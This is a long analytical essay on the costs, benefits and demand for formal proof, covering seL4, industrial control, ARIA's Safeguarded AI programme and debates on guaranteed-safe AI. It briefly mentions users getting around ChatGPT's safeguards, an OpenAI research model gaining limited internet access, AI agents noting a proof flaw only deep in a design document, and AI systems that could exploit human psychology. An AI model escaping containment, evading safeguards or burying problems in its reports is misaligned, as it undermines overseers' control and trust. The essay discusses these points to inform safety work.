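The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much proof work it requires. seL4's new way of replying to messages was a small piece of code, but it broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took 17% of the effort the original proof had taken. A developer on the seL4 mailing list compared predicting this effort to predicting the cost of a software project, and called the upkeep significant but manageable, partly because the team picks changes that suit the existing design.

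The seL4 team also leaves some features unproved. New features often stay on an experimental branch until they are verified, and 2024 slides from the project list 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations as verified. A car supplier with a new product generation every two or three years might not be able to wait for the proofs, and would then ship the unproved version.

A closed-loop proof also requires work that depends on the processor. The stopping car's rule uses ε, the longest time between two runs of the controller, and someone has to establish that figure for the real hardware. Sillitoe (2026) describes extending seL4's timing analysis, which computes upper limits on how long the kernel's code can run, to 64-bit RISC-V processors. This took a recent graduate who was new to the method five to six months of full-time work.

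### The few figures for hybrid systems

Nobody appears to have published the total hours that a closed-loop proof of an industrial controller takes, including modelling and maintenance. Researchers instead describe the work in general terms. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014) write that serious verification teams often need specialists in robotics, control theory, software engineering, logic and real algebraic geometry. In *Towards CPS Verification Engineering* (2020), Müller, Mitsch and colleagues call creating valid models one of the biggest bottlenecks. They also found that existing libraries of reusable, already proved components were limited to specific scenarios, so each new project has to build much of its model from scratch.

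One of the few cost figures comes from *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), which tested the language model GPT-5 on five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. GPT-5 wrote a proof script and KeYmaera X checked it. If the proof failed, GPT-5 summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. KeYmaera X's own automation could not prove any of the five, but with GPT-5 it proved all of them, for about $6 to $16 each in model charges.

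The cooling-system proof cost about $13 this way, while a human expert had needed three days. Kabra and colleagues call the three-day figure anecdotal, and it covers one person's work on one problem. They also prepared the five models carefully themselves and don't report how long that took. Their result therefore shows that proving has become very cheap once a good model exists, but not how much it costs to build the model.

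### What AI agents have changed

The cost of formal proof has also fallen for software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, a 2026 paper on proofs in the theorem prover Coq, attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand, and reports that general coding agents now do better than specialised proof systems.

The clearest example is xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to write proofs of properties of its 6,657-line kernel. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. Even if both researchers worked full time throughout, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the seL4-specific part of the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the two theorems differ and the xv6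 project could build on newer tools.

The xv6 proof is also far longer, with about 240 lines for each line of kernel code, compared with about 23 for seL4 in 2009. Researchers often use this ratio to compare projects, but it means "very little" according to the blog microkerneldude. The xv6 proof supports that view, since it took much less human effort than seL4's shorter proof.

Proofs have also become easier to maintain. Every change to xv6 alters the compiled program that the proofs cover, and each time an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. On seL4, people needed two or three days to re-verify even a small optimisation.

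People still had to do the design work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents "not at all good" at introducing suitable abstractions, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Three parts of the proof needed three attempts each because the researchers had not understood the problem well enough to state the goal precisely. At one point, the theorem about surviving a crash was worthless because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

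A closed-loop proof can fail in the same way, as with the controller that passed because its model moved the obstacle out of the car's path. If proofs have been rare mainly because of their cost, carmakers should start using more of them within a few years, but cheap proofs will change little if the main reason is modelling.

### A break-even rule

A proof pays for itself when

M + P + U < T + p × L

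where M is the cost of modelling, P the cost of proving, U the cost of upkeep and T the cost of the tests that the proof replaces. L is the loss to the firm from a serious fault, and p is the chance that such a fault would reach customers without the proof but not with it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proof costs £600,000, made up of £250,000 for modelling, £200,000 for proving and £150,000 for upkeep. The proof saves £100,000 of tests, and a serious fault would cost the firm £20 million. If the proof has a 1% chance of preventing that fault, its expected benefit is £100,000 + £200,000 = £300,000, and it isn't worth buying. If the chance is 3%, the expected benefit is £700,000, and the proof is worth buying. It breaks even at 2.5%.

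Several things can move that threshold:

- **Faults outside the model.** Suppose there is a 4% chance of a serious fault, but half of such faults come from worn brakes, bad sensors or other things the model leaves out. Then p is only 2%, and the proof no longer pays.
- **Who bears the loss.** If insurers, drivers or a supplier bear half of the £20 million, the firm needs a p of 5%.
- **Reuse.** If five products share one model and proof, and each has its own upkeep, the threshold falls to 0.7%.
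- **AI agents.** If agents cut the costs of proving and upkeep by 90% and leave modelling unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.9%.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Suppose a firm has sold 50 products without a serious control fault. That record would occur 61% of the time if the chance of a fault were 1% per product, and still 22% of the time if it were 3%. The firm can't tell from its own history whether p is above the threshold where proof pays for itself. It would need about 119 products without a serious fault to rule out a p of 2.5% with 95% confidence. Planting faults in a design, as the aerospace company did to judge vendors' tools, can show what share a proof would catch, but not how often real faults occur.

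"Unclear benefit" is therefore a real reason to decline formal proof. Two well-informed managers can reach opposite conclusions from the same record, and the one who declines to pay can point to a definite saving.

### Chips and flight code

In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, because a look-up table in the circuit lacked five entries. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million. It later used formal proof widely on its arithmetic circuits.

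The property to be proved is that each result equals the exact mathematical answer, rounded as the industry's arithmetic standard requires. Nobody has to build a separate model, because the circuit design exactly describes what the chip computes. The work was only partly automatic. Intel's engineers reported in 2009 that proof for the execution unit of the Core i7 processor had taken about 20 person-years. They said proof had become the main method of checking the unit, and that they had dropped the usual coverage-driven testing. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, the proof cost $5 million, or about 1% of Intel's charge for the Pentium flaw. Preventing a 1% chance of another such flaw would justify that cost, even without counting the savings on testing.

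Airbus used formal proof to show a more modest property of its flight software, that it never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads outside an array. In 2003 the analyser Astrée proved this for the main flight-control program of the A340, about 132,000 lines of C. Astrée derived its model from the code and ran without human help, but specialists had first adapted it to this family of programs, for example by adding a way to bound the values in digital filters. Airbus could then use it on later versions. The recorded benefit is the proof, with no figure for money saved.

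### Cloud services and machine software

Amazon's cloud business uses formal proof to check the rules that determine who may read a customer's data. A customer writes a short access policy, Amazon's software translates it into logic, and a solver checks across all possible requests whether the policy allows public access. The customer doesn't need to know anything about proof. By 2022, Amazon's tools were sending about a billion queries a day to such solvers.

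In *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman et al., 2024), Chapman, who works at Amazon Web Services, describes the benefit of proof as trust, because the result holds for all users and configurations and customers don't have to test a nearly infinite number of cases. This is an employee's account and includes no figures. It still adds to the break-even rule, because a proof that customers can see may also bring in sales.

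The example closest to physical machines is Dezyne, a commercial language for control software. Its users include Philips, Thermo Fisher and ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns on chips. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven engineers at companies that use Dezyne. The engineers write their program in Dezyne, which generates the C or C++ code, so the model being checked is the program itself. The tool automatically checks that components never deadlock, follow their agreed interfaces and never reach states the programmer has marked as illegal. One interviewee could always split a design into parts that took minutes to verify.

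The interviewees reported fewer surprises in code that controls hardware and less work finding faults, and all seven thought that formal methods shorten the time to market. The study's setup favoured positive answers, because the vendor's managers chose whom to interview and one of the paper's authors works for the vendor. Even so, five of the seven thought it possible to assess a complex system's quality without formal methods. Chiari and colleagues found so little economic data that they urge companies to publish what formal methods save them. The one cost–benefit analysis they cite, for railway communications, uses theoretical estimates.

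Dezyne doesn't support timing or floating-point numbers, which limits its use for hybrid control. It could not check the stopping car's rule. In an example from the paper, it shows within seconds that a car's cruise control never leaves the throttle active while the driver presses a pedal, but the car's speed is controlled by a separate component that Dezyne doesn't analyse. Dezyne's customers have bought proofs about the logic of their machines and used other methods for the motion.

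### What closed-loop proof usually lacks

The four uses share features that should favour proof under the break-even rule. An exact digital model makes M small, a property that applies to many products spreads the cost, automatic tools reduce P and U, and a firm that pays for its own failures has a large L. The table compares the four uses with three cases from earlier sections. Its entries are judgements, and those in the last column are the least certain.

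| Use of proof | Exact model | Same property for many products | Automatic for the engineer | Who pays for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's arithmetic circuits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly Intel |
| Airbus flight code | Yes | Yes | Yes, once adapted | Airbus and airlines |
| Amazon access policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Customers, and Amazon through lost trust |
| Dezyne | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly the machine maker |
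| Ford's coasting and clutch code | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly Ford |
| ACAS X collision avoidance | No | Yes | No | Airlines, passengers and the public |
| Typical closed-loop controller | No | Rarely | Rarely | Maker, supplier, insurers and drivers |

The biggest difference is in the model each proof relies on. The xv6 proof uses an official mathematical description of RISC-V processors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and reported an error in that description, and correcting it helps everyone who uses the description. No such shared description exists for the brakes of a particular car.

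A defect may also cost a carmaker less than it cost Intel, because a carmaker can often correct control software with an update, while Intel could not repair a chip it had already sold. A recall can still be very expensive, though.

Ford does not fit this explanation well. Its generated code was an exact model, a commercial tool decided 80% of the properties, and a carmaker pays for its own recalls, yet Ford has not reported routine use of proof. One possible reason is that the features were not safety-critical, which made L small. Another is that the requirements applied only to those features. A requirement like "never divide by zero" can be written once and reused, but each of Ford's 112 requirements needed its own analysis. An exact model is therefore not enough if the firm has to work out new properties for every product.

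The FAA paid for a proof about the collision-avoidance system ACAS X even though there was no exact model or push-button tool. The requirement was the same for every airliner, so one proof could cover a whole fleet, and the FAA, as a public body, was willing to pay for safety that benefits others. This suggests that reusing a proof can make up for the cost of the model, and that collision avoidance is a more promising market for closed-loop proof than engine control, where each design has its own equations and tolerances.

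Even a tool with an exact model can fail commercially. Chiari and colleagues cite a report for the German government's information security office, which found that several commercial developers of formal tools could not keep maintaining them, partly because the tools had so few users. One of these tools was Esterel Studio, used to design digital control systems. A vendor of closed-loop tools would have fewer engineers to sell to and would also need a plant model from each customer.

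## Demand for guaranteed-safe AI so far

Guaranteed-safe AI would apply the method behind the stopping-car proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name and a definition. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. One of its two lead authors, David Dalrymple, was setting up a £59 million programme at a British funding agency to build such systems and find uses for them. That programme is the closest anyone has come to testing demand for guaranteed-safe AI.

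### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe system needs three components, each of which has a counterpart in a closed-loop proof. The world model predicts how the AI's output would affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model, ideally a proof that other people can check.

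| Guaranteed-safe AI | Closed-loop proof | The stopping car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Plant model | Equations of motion, with limits on braking and delay |
| Safety specification | Requirement | The car never passes the obstacle |
| Verifier | Proof tool | KeYmaera X |
| AI system | Controller | The software that chooses to accelerate or brake |

The verifier can check an output without examining how the AI produced it, much as an online verifier checks a car's planned path but not its planner. The world model is harder to build because it has to cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, including how people react. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably, so they suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them. Mobileye's rule does this for the car ahead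 by assuming it may brake at any rate up to B.

The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose the AI acts for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the AI is provably safe in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless someone can establish how accurate the model is.

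Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Falsification, which Toyota's engineers found useful, closely resembles level 4, where an automated tool uses each test's result to choose the next test.

One of their eight examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a set of rules, some of which take priority over others, and its world model covers the car, other road users, the weather and people's preferences. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. This is a simplex architecture like the one Hasuo recommends, but with a far larger model than any used in the collision proofs.

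Most of the paper's argument for demand concerns governments, and it will create customers only if governments act on it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to demonstrate its safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that tests alone can't show that it is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that parties who don't trust each other could all check the same proof, just as the ability to verify nuclear activities helped countries agree on treaties.

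The argument for private buyers is that a firm has to pay for a thorough set of tests again for each new AI system, but could reuse a specification and a verification method. In the break-even calculation, reuse across five products cut the threshold from 2.5% to 0.7%. But the saving depends on new systems sharing the old specification, and at Ford each feature had its own requirements.

### ARIA's trial of demand

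The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, began its Safeguarded AI programme with three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning that would use those tools, and applications. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), its call for the applications strand, ARIA aimed to disprove the view that guaranteed-safe AI has no more economic value than ordinary AI.

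ARIA planned to divide £5.4 million among about ten teams, which would spend 12 to 15 months learning what customers needed and writing models and specifications by hand. In a second phase, two to four teams would use the programme's new tools to build products, with a total budget of £8.4 million or £8.2 million (the call gives both figures). ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using one of these products in its actual work.

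The conditions favoured guaranteed-safe AI because applicants had to choose a problem that scientists already understood, where small errors in the starting data would not ruin the predictions and where AI's unreliability was already preventing its use. Full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. ARIA offered to fund prospective customers as well as developers, so a customer's participation is weaker evidence of demand than a purchase would be.

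ARIA left out software verification because it thought AI researchers already considered that possible and valuable. It wanted to demonstrate something new on systems that combine software with physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page, lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams took part. An equal split of the budget would have given each team £600,000.

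PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project on AI agents that learn to coordinate devices at the edge of the electricity grid. The researchers write that the lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators from adopting such agents. If they are right, a guarantee would remove an obstacle to adoption. But this claim was one of their reasons for starting the project, not a finding from it.

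Engineers in the energy industry may also want things that a proof does not provide. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, reports in *AI Reg Lab* (2026) that engineers need to understand how an AI system reaches its classifications and predictions, how reliable these are likely to be, and what the system has changed. Operators also need the authority and skills to challenge its outputs. A guarantee would help with reliability but would not explain why the system made a recommendation.

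### Interviews with drug companies

The most detailed results come from drug supply chains. HASH, a startup whose software combines company data and automates decisions, conducted more than 100 interviews in 2025 with over 80 people at more than 40 companies and published the findings in *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. HASH hopes to sell to this market, so it had a reason to look for demand.

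One of its proposed uses is a gatekeeper for shipments of refrigerated medicines, many of which must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Such a shipment is a hybrid system, like the stopping car, because its temperature changes continuously while the shipper makes discrete choices about routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a container at 6 °C is warming by 0.1 to 0.3 °C an hour in a hot airport. An AI planner proposes waiting eight hours for a cheap flight. The world model predicts a temperature between 6.8 and 8.4 °C by then, so the verifier rejects the plan. The planner then proposes a flight that leaves in five hours and has a refrigerated hold. The container would reach at most 7.5 °C before loading, so the verifier accepts.

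HASH cites an estimate that the industry loses more than $35 billion a year to such temperature problems. Its interviewees largely agreed about what was wrong with their supply chains, including slow manual work and decisions based on intuition. Their interest in AI varied much more. Some companies were working towards supply chains that need minimal human intervention, while others were trying out AI for drafting meeting minutes. Only a few had a staged plan for adopting it.

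Many interviewees did not want full automation in the near term. They wanted to check, approve and change the AI's decisions before they took effect. This reduces the need for a guarantee because a person remains responsible for each decision.

The best evidence of demand is a complaint that users often repeated an AI system's analysis by hand, even when it made few errors, because they could not trace its reasoning or be sure of the result. A proof might let them skip that step, but so might a clear record of how the system reached its answer. HASH does not report that anyone asked for a mathematical proof or named a price for one.

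Lack of access to data was the most consistent barrier to pilot projects. Some factory equipment stores its data only locally, and suppliers may be unable or unwilling to share theirs. Planners often keep much of the reasoning behind their decisions in their heads. Toyota had detailed models of its engines but lacked tools that could handle them. Drug companies often have no complete description of the process they would want to model, so they would have to begin modelling at an earlier stage.

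The specifications also need work. For refrigerated medicines, HASH's rule that the system must never allow delivery of a product that has failed is fairly precise, but its rule that the system must meet overall business and patient needs when it redirects products is as hard to formalise as many of Ford's requirements. For planning factory capacity five to ten years ahead, HASH acknowledges that the system could offer only probabilities.

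HASH advises companies to start by combining their data and writing down how they make decisions, then add monitoring, predictions and recommendations, and automate suitable decisions last. Because each step is useful by itself, the first ones are easier to sell, but a customer can also stop before paying for any guarantee. Similarly, much of the benefit in Ford's trial came from clearer requirements, before the tool had checked any code.

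In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), a June interview, HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, argued that 99% accuracy is not good enough when an error could leave a hospital without a drug. Ciaran Morinan, the chief technology officer, said that large organisations can be slow to adopt new ways of working. The company was running pilots and still looking for partners in drugs, chemicals, defence and food production. It gives pilot partners free use of its platform, so the pilots show that some firms are curious, but a paid contract would be much stronger evidence of demand.

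### Why ARIA changed its plan

ARIA called off the second phase before any team could offer customers a finished product. The changes began in November 2025 with the machine-learning strand, under which one non-profit was due to receive £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would probably emerge without it. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

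In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second call for applications in physical systems, for reasons given on the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*. The call was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded from AI progress that this was wrong. It let the existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

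A revised programme thesis followed in May 2026. Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, now aims instead to make society more resilient to AI risks. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the change. One is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18 million into mathematical tools, and the other is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

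Neither reason is a lack of customers, so the change of plan doesn't show that firms rejected guaranteed-safe AI. The trial ended too early to show whether they would have bought it. The second reason does affect future demand. If governments had agreed that powerful AI may run only behind a gatekeeper, developers would have needed guarantees whether or not these saved them money. Without such an agreement, suppliers have to persuade each customer that a guarantee is worth its price.

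The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. After a call dated 20 May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The average of £2.75 million per project is more than four times the average in the first applications phase. A separate team of specialists tests the verified software by attacking it. According to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*, more teams can still apply for about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

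Dalrymple gave two reasons for the new focus. First, AI was affecting society sooner than expected, so the programme needed results quickly, and results come faster in information technology. Second, AI systems were becoming able to carry out long research tasks on their own, and Dalrymple wanted tools that would let people oversee that work closely. Cybersecurity also had a precedent in HACMS, a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by specialists on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

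The move to cybersecurity also fits the record of what firms have paid for. Intel, Airbus and Amazon all found uses for proof where they had an exact model, and code is its own exact model. ARIA is now pursuing the kind of verification it set aside in 2024 as already established, and has postponed the kind that firms rarely use. It still intends to return to physical systems, and Ammann names energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027, the programme's final year.

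### What AI laws ask for

Laws could create demand for proof by allowing it in place of some other evidence, as DO-333 does for aircraft software. None of the four main laws on advanced AI appears to do this.

| Law | What it requires | What a formal proof could do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight | Support claims about accuracy and robustness |
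| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Add to the evidence |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | Appear in the framework if the developer chooses |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Appear in the framework if the developer chooses |
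| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Give auditors evidence they can check |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a quantitative guarantee. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply. Article 9 requires providers to test such systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. A proof that the chance of failure is below a given threshold would fit this rule well, but so would enough tests. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests, and a proof might then be cheaper. But the Act does not set the threshold, and providers have little reason to choose one so hard to meet.

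Europe could still give developers credit for proofs through technical standards. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system complies if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. A standard that accepted a proof in place of some tests would reduce a provider's costs. Such a standard would do little for cars and aircraft, which the Act mostly leaves to their own safety rules. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, so a developer with a proof would still have to do that testing.

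The American state laws mainly require large developers to publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a developer could promise in its plan to prove certain properties of its systems, but the state can fine developers up to $1 million for not following their own plans. Such a promise therefore adds a legal risk without removing any other duty. New York's requirements are similar, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

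An Illinois law may offer a better opportunity for safety proofs. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors need evidence they can check for themselves, and a small program can check a finished proof, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it. However, auditors can also examine test results and internal records, which developers will have anyway.

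### Safety cases at AI companies

Developers may also create some demand themselves. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that UL 4600 calls for in autonomous products. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases for AI too, but with quantified guarantees. A company can write a safety case without any proof, so OpenAI's decision allows for formal proofs but doesn't require them.

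Some claims are better suited to proof than others. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a model of what people do with advice. Engineers who want to prove that a program in a test environment can't open an internet connection can work from the environment's code, as the seL4 team worked from its kernel's code. OpenAI has a reason to care about such containment, since it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

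If AI companies start paying for formal proof, they are therefore likely to begin with containment software. It has an exact model, many AI systems can run inside the same environment, and the company would suffer much of the damage from a failure. But such a proof would cover only the software around the AI, not whether the AI's advice, plans or code are safe once they leave the test environment. Guaranteed-safe AI is meant to solve that harder problem.

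## Does the history carry over to guaranteed-safe AI?

Demand for guarantees about an AI system's advice and plans depends partly on whether anyone can produce them. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson used the history of proofs about machines to argue that nobody will do so soon. He was criticising the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier paper by two of those colleagues, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for proofs that, for example, a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if nobody worried about AI. Dickson reasoned that if they were remotely practical, several examples should come to mind at once, and none do.

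### Testing the sceptical argument

The conclusion follows only if no such proofs exist, if they would be very valuable, and if firms soon adopt whatever is both valuable and practical.

Dickson is nearly right that no engineered system comes with a proof about its physical behaviour. The proofs behind ACAS X and the self-checking research cars concern models of aircraft and cars, and no maker appears to have needed such a proof to sell a product. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing.

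The rover also shows why a partial proof can be valuable. By Dickson's account, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50% to 40%. That is a large gain on an expensive mission, and a space agency might pay for it without requiring a proof about the landing.

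The history gives less reason to think that proofs about physical behaviour would be very valuable. A proof would save the supplier of an emergency-braking system little testing, and a firm can't tell from its own record how often a proof would prevent a serious fault.

Firms also skip proofs that are practical to do. Tools can now verify small brake controllers, yet there is no sign that brake suppliers routinely do so. One possible reason is the Catch-22 that Scania's engineers described, in which nobody invests in the methods until someone has shown that they work.

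The lack of examples is therefore weaker evidence than Dickson suggests. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether such proofs are practical. If they are impractical, there will certainly be no examples, but there may also be none if they are practical, because firms see little benefit. If the chance of finding none despite the proofs being practical is 5%, the odds become twenty to one against practicality, but if it is 50%, they are only two to one. The trials at Ford and Scania suggest that the higher figure is closer to the truth.

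This doesn't help the sellers of guaranteed-safe AI much, because it means only that their product is unwanted rather than impossible. But cheaper proofs or larger losses could create demand for something that firms have merely found to be poor value.

Dickson also objects, on grounds that don't depend on history, that many of the dangers people fear from AI involve things nobody can model. Toyota's specialists could at least write down equations for their engine, but to predict whether a new virus would harm people, a verifier would need something like a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life.

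In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about Dalrymple and colleagues' framework. He argued that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches the real world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means working out directly what could go wrong. Ford's trial fits this view, since much of its benefit came from clarifying the requirements before any proof.

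### How supporters reply

Some supporters answer that Dickson attacked a stronger claim than the one they make. Martinez Suñe pointed out that a safety specification can include probabilities, so the framework doesn't require a failure rate of zero. The correction is fair, but it weakens the case for buying a proof, because a customer who will accept a probability can often get one from simulation, as researchers did for Toyota's most detailed engine model.

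Omohundro's answer on DNA synthesisers was to propose a narrower proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else, so nobody would have to simulate a human body. The proof would concern the machine's software and electronics, so it would resemble those that firms have already paid for. However, the safety of the whole arrangement would then depend on the board's list, which no proof covers.

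Dickson also doubted that customers could check such a proof for themselves. They could check the mathematics, but could not easily confirm that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it, which would help with machines but adds equipment that the customer must trust. The difficulty of checking matters for demand because Dalrymple and colleagues present shared checking as one of the main attractions of a proof.

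#### Intelligent adversaries

In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro noted that engineers have used tested rules for materials and structures to build millions of bridges that stand for decades. An AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean, a general-purpose theorem prover, that the design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof. But Omohundro didn't think ordinary engineering standards would be enough in future. Tests estimate failure rates well when real use resembles the tests. Attackers look for the rare inputs that the tests missed, and powerful AI systems will make such attackers common.

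The 2026 falsification contest shows how large this effect can be. Random search never broke the transmission's speed limit in 15,000 simulations, so a tester would conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 5,000 causes a violation. A tool that learned from each simulation needed only about 31 to break it. An attacker would also learn from each attempt, so a low failure rate in random tests is a poor predictor of how long an attack would take.

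Makers of engines and brakes have rarely had to design against opponents of this kind, so demand for proofs may be higher than theirs where such opponents exist. In the break-even rule, an attacker raises the chance that a hidden fault will cause a loss. Omohundro also suggested that formal methods are rare in software because testing works fairly well and firms can fix errors later, while hardware makers use them more because late fixes are expensive. Intel's experience after the Pentium flaw supports the point about hardware.

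But attackers also make the modelling harder. One participant in the discussion replied to Omohundro that a person who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that satisfies every rule, because the rules assume a designer who wants it to stand. A proof of compliance would then be correct but wouldn't show that the bridge was safe. Similarly, a proof about the stopping car protects against an attacker who sends strange inputs to the controller, but not against one who pours oil on the road.

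Another exchange concerned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A sceptic asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. Proving it from basic physics is hopeless, while proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial because the diagram assumes that power sources never fail. Someone has to choose a model with a level of detail in between, and a threat may come from something the model leaves out. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures in general, but argued that they can limit how likely failures are and how much damage they cause.

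#### Ammann's narrower defence

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered the critics in early 2025. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends only the use of formal methods for AI safety that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. In a passage that one critic quoted, Ammann describes the approach as meant for AI systems so capable that people may no longer be safe interacting with them directly, because the systems could model and exploit human psychology.

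The critic asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, one that leaves out no real reaction. A supporter could answer that people would never talk to the system. It would receive a formal problem, such as a chip design task, and return a solution with a proof, as Omohundro also proposed, so it would not need a model of human psychology. The critic had anticipated this answer and asked what fraction of economically valuable work could be done that way. That fraction would determine the size of the market, and nobody in the discussion estimated it.

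Critics and supporters came closest to agreement on software. In the replies to Ammann, a commenter who thought most of the proposal was far from working still considered AI-assisted software security realistic. Under Dickson's post, an enthusiast for programs that carry their own proofs called the proposals about the physical world wildly unrealistic. ARIA later decided to start with cybersecurity, which is consistent with these views.

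### Layers of protection instead of one guarantee

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of critical computer systems, agree with Omohundro that tests alone can't justify very high confidence, since makers of the most critical systems aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. They argue that confidence at that level also requires engineers to understand how a component works inside, and they consider this infeasible for machine learning at present. They call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative".

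They would assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems that guard it. A guard may need some machine learning, for instance to recognise other vehicles, in which case a still simpler system guards it. The chain ends in conventional software that engineers can verify. Engineers have long done much the same with commercial software of uncertain quality when they had to use it in a critical system.

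Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI driver makes a dangerous decision once in 1,000 journeys and its guard misses one in 1,000 of those. If the two fail independently, a dangerous decision gets through once in a million journeys. Now suppose that a tenth of the AI's mistakes happen in fog and that the guard's camera can't see in fog either. A dangerous decision then gets through about once in 10,000 journeys, a hundred times as often. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby put so much weight on diversity between layers and regard perception as the hardest part.

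Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal has a lot in common with guaranteed-safe AI, since both put a verifier between the AI and the world. But Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantified guarantee for the whole system from a single world model, while Bloomfield and Rushby want each layer to reduce the risk and expect none of them to be complete. With the layered approach, engineers would need to prove only the simplest layers correct, as in Hasuo's simplex architecture.

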